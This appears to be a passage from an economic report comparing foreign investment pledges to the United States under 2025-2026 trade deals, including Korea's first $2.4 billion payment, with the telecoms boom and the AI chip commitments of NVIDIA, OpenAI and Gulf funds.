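In 2025 the United States lowered its planned tariffs for several partners in return for promises to invest. IANS's *Trump touts $19.1 trillion investment surge* (2026) reported Trump's claim in June 2026 that the country had attracted $19.1 trillion of commitments in a year. Foreign direct investment worldwide was $1.6 trillion in 2025. The White House also counts plans by American companies, but they cannot explain most of the gap.

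| Partner | Promise | Position in autumn 2026 | Known to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $550 billion | $109 billion assigned to projects | Unknown |
| South Korea | $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding | One project confirmed, two under consideration | $2.4 billion |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE | Over $2 trillion | No single list of projects | Unknown |
| European Union | $600 billion of investment, plus $40 billion of US AI chips | Companies decide for themselves | Unknown |

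South Korea's payment is the best documented. The country pledged US$350 billion in return for a cut in tariffs from 25% to 15% (Yonhap, *1st US project under tariff pact nears finish line*, 2026), and set up a state corporation in June 2026 to manage the pledge (CNA, *South Korea launches company to manage US$350 billion US investment pledge*, 2026). The first project, a gas-fired power plant at Encinal, Texas, stalled over rising costs and the question of who would own it (Nam, *Korea's 1st US investment project stalled over unclear terms*, 2026). The government confirmed the plant on 22 September despite doubts about its profitability (Kim, Lee and Lee, *South Korea confirms first project under $350 billion US investment pact*, 2026), and sent $2.4 billion on 1 October (손, *대미투자 첫 24억弗 송금…韓은 일정대로, 美 발표가 늦었다*, 2026).

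That payment came about 14 months after the two governments agreed on the pledge, and it covers 0.7% of the total. Korea's agreement also limits cash payments to $20 billion a year, so the $200 billion outside shipbuilding will take at least ten years to pay.

The plant is meant to supply AI data centres, according to Ko (2026) in *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists*. Nam puts its capacity at 6.3 gigawatts and its cost at $25 billion. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, that could run about 2 million NVIDIA Blackwell chips. Korea's money doesn't pay for any chips, but a plant of that size could remove the obstacle that has delayed sites in Texas and New Mexico.

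Japan has assigned its pledged money faster. It assigned $36 billion in its first package and $73 billion in the next, according to УНН's *Япония вложит $550 млрд в США в обмен на более низкие пошлины*. That is 20% of the $550 billion it promised, a year after Japan and the United States signed the terms. At an even pace towards the January 2029 deadline, it would have assigned 30%. Japan plans to provide most of the money as loans and guarantees from state lenders, so assigned money is spent only as builders draw on it.

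Most of the opening package was for a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant in southern Ohio. The operator, SB Energy, is a SoftBank company that also leases property to OpenAI in the same area. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Japan's trade minister said AI and chips would feature heavily in the next round.

Only the European pledge specifically includes AI chips. The EU described the $40 billion of chip purchases, about a third of NVIDIA's sales in the October 2026 quarter, as an intention. The European Commission also cannot order private companies to make the $600 billion of investments.

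The Gulf figure is the hardest to test. The Middle East Observer's *Trump Secures Historic $2 Tn Investment Package During Gulf Tour* (2025) put the commitments from Trump's May 2025 visit at over $2 trillion. Gulf sovereign funds invested roughly $27 billion in the United States in the first half of 2026, or about $54 billion a year. At that rate they would need about 37 years to reach $2 trillion. This comparison understates progress because the pledges also include aircraft and arms purchases and money from private companies, but even at twice that rate, nearly half of the sum would remain unspent after a decade.

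Official statistics are not yet enough to determine how much the deals achieved. ITIF's *Big announcements small results FDI falls yet again* (2025) explains that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis counts an investment only once the money is spent, so a $50 billion factory adds nothing to the figures when it is announced. Talking Points Memo's *One Year Later, Some of Trump’s Trade Deals Are Real* reports that, as of August 2026, federal data gave no indication that new foreign investment came from the trade deals. Foreign money was flowing into American AI, but separately from those agreements. Investors seem to have wanted AI assets anyway, so a government would not increase chip demand by counting those purchases towards its pledge.

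The deals also depend on the threat of tariffs, which could weaken. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's original tariffs, and a lower court blocked their replacement. Korea paid anyway, partly to protect its 15% tariff rate, and Washington has since pressed it to join a $54 billion gas project in Alaska. A partner that pays for tariff relief has little reason to continue if the relief disappears or Washington keeps asking for more.

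### The telecoms boom

American telecoms companies carried out their investment plans between 1996 and 2001, spending more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, on fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. But they had built for internet traffic that doubled every 100 days, or grew more than twelvefold a year, when it was only doubling about once a year. By 2002, less than 5% of the installed fibre was estimated to be in use.

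Telecom equipment makers lent their customers money so they would keep buying. Lucent, the largest American one, had promised customers about $8 billion in financing at the peak in 2000, more than a quarter of its annual sales. It gave the wireless company Winstar a credit line of up to $2 billion, and Winstar owed it about $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001. Over its 2001 and 2002 financial years, Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for loans and bills it did not expect to collect.

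The lost sales hurt far more than the bad loans. Lucent's revenue fell from about $29 billion in its 2000 financial year to $8.5 billion in 2003, and it lost about $28 billion over 2001 and 2002. Cisco, a network equipment maker, had lent much less, but its sales fell 30% in a single quarter in early 2001 and it wrote off $2.2 billion of inventory and parts.

NVIDIA's largest guarantee, up to $105 billion for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, is also about a quarter of a year's sales. But NVIDIA is much more profitable than Lucent was. Lucent's provisions in 2000 were roughly 12% of its sales and nearly three times its profit that year. Provisions of 12% of NVIDIA's expected sales this year would be about $51 billion, less than its profit in the latest quarter. NVIDIA could survive the failure of a large customer, but a fall in orders on Lucent's scale would be more dangerous because NVIDIA has also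 promised $390 billion to its suppliers.

Online video and smartphones eventually created demand for fibre, but too late for many of the original owners. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002. ST Telemedia, a company owned by Singapore's Temasek, bought 61.5% of it for $250 million the next year. The cable was still usable when traffic grew, but a chip that loses its value evenly over six years would be worth only a sixth of its price after a five-year wait for demand.

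The main objection to this comparison is that AI chips are in heavy use. Unused fibre was visible in the data by 2001, whereas rents for older GPUs rose during 2026. The higher rents are good evidence of strong demand now, but telecoms suppliers also had full order books until late 2000.

### Which precedents fit today's commitments

The four older pledges are too few to estimate how often each type of commitment is carried out, but they differ enough to be useful. The Vision Fund's investors had the cash, a contract and a manager with reasons to spend quickly. Foxconn and Saudi Arabia announced their amounts beside a president before anyone had decided what to buy.

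MGX's $49 billion fund most resembles the first Vision Fund, since its capital is also committed and comes partly from Abu Dhabi. Its managers will probably spend most of the money within a few years, and much of it will go into shares. NVIDIA's $500 billion financing platforms look more like the second Vision Fund, because they depend on memorandums that investors have not yet turned into final agreements. But their partners have specific equipment to finance and customers who want it.

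Like the Saudi pledges of 2017, the Gulf campuses began at state visits. Abu Dhabi's campus has done somewhat better so far, since its first phase covers a fifth of the promised capacity and already has two finished buildings. Humain's known purchases are about 2% of its chip target, which puts them further behind than the Saudi arms contracts were at a similar age. The Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, where work has barely begun, is more like Foxconn's factory.

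None of the four closely matches the hyperscalers' purchase commitments. These companies have signed contracts and earn large profits, and their past capex plans have turned into spending within the year. They are more likely to disappoint chipmakers by spending everything they promised and then stopping orders, as happened in telecoms, than by spending less than they promised.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to classify because its contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are much firmer than pledges made during state visits, but it cannot pay for them from its current revenue. Winstar also had a contract to buy equipment from Lucent before it went bankrupt in 2001.
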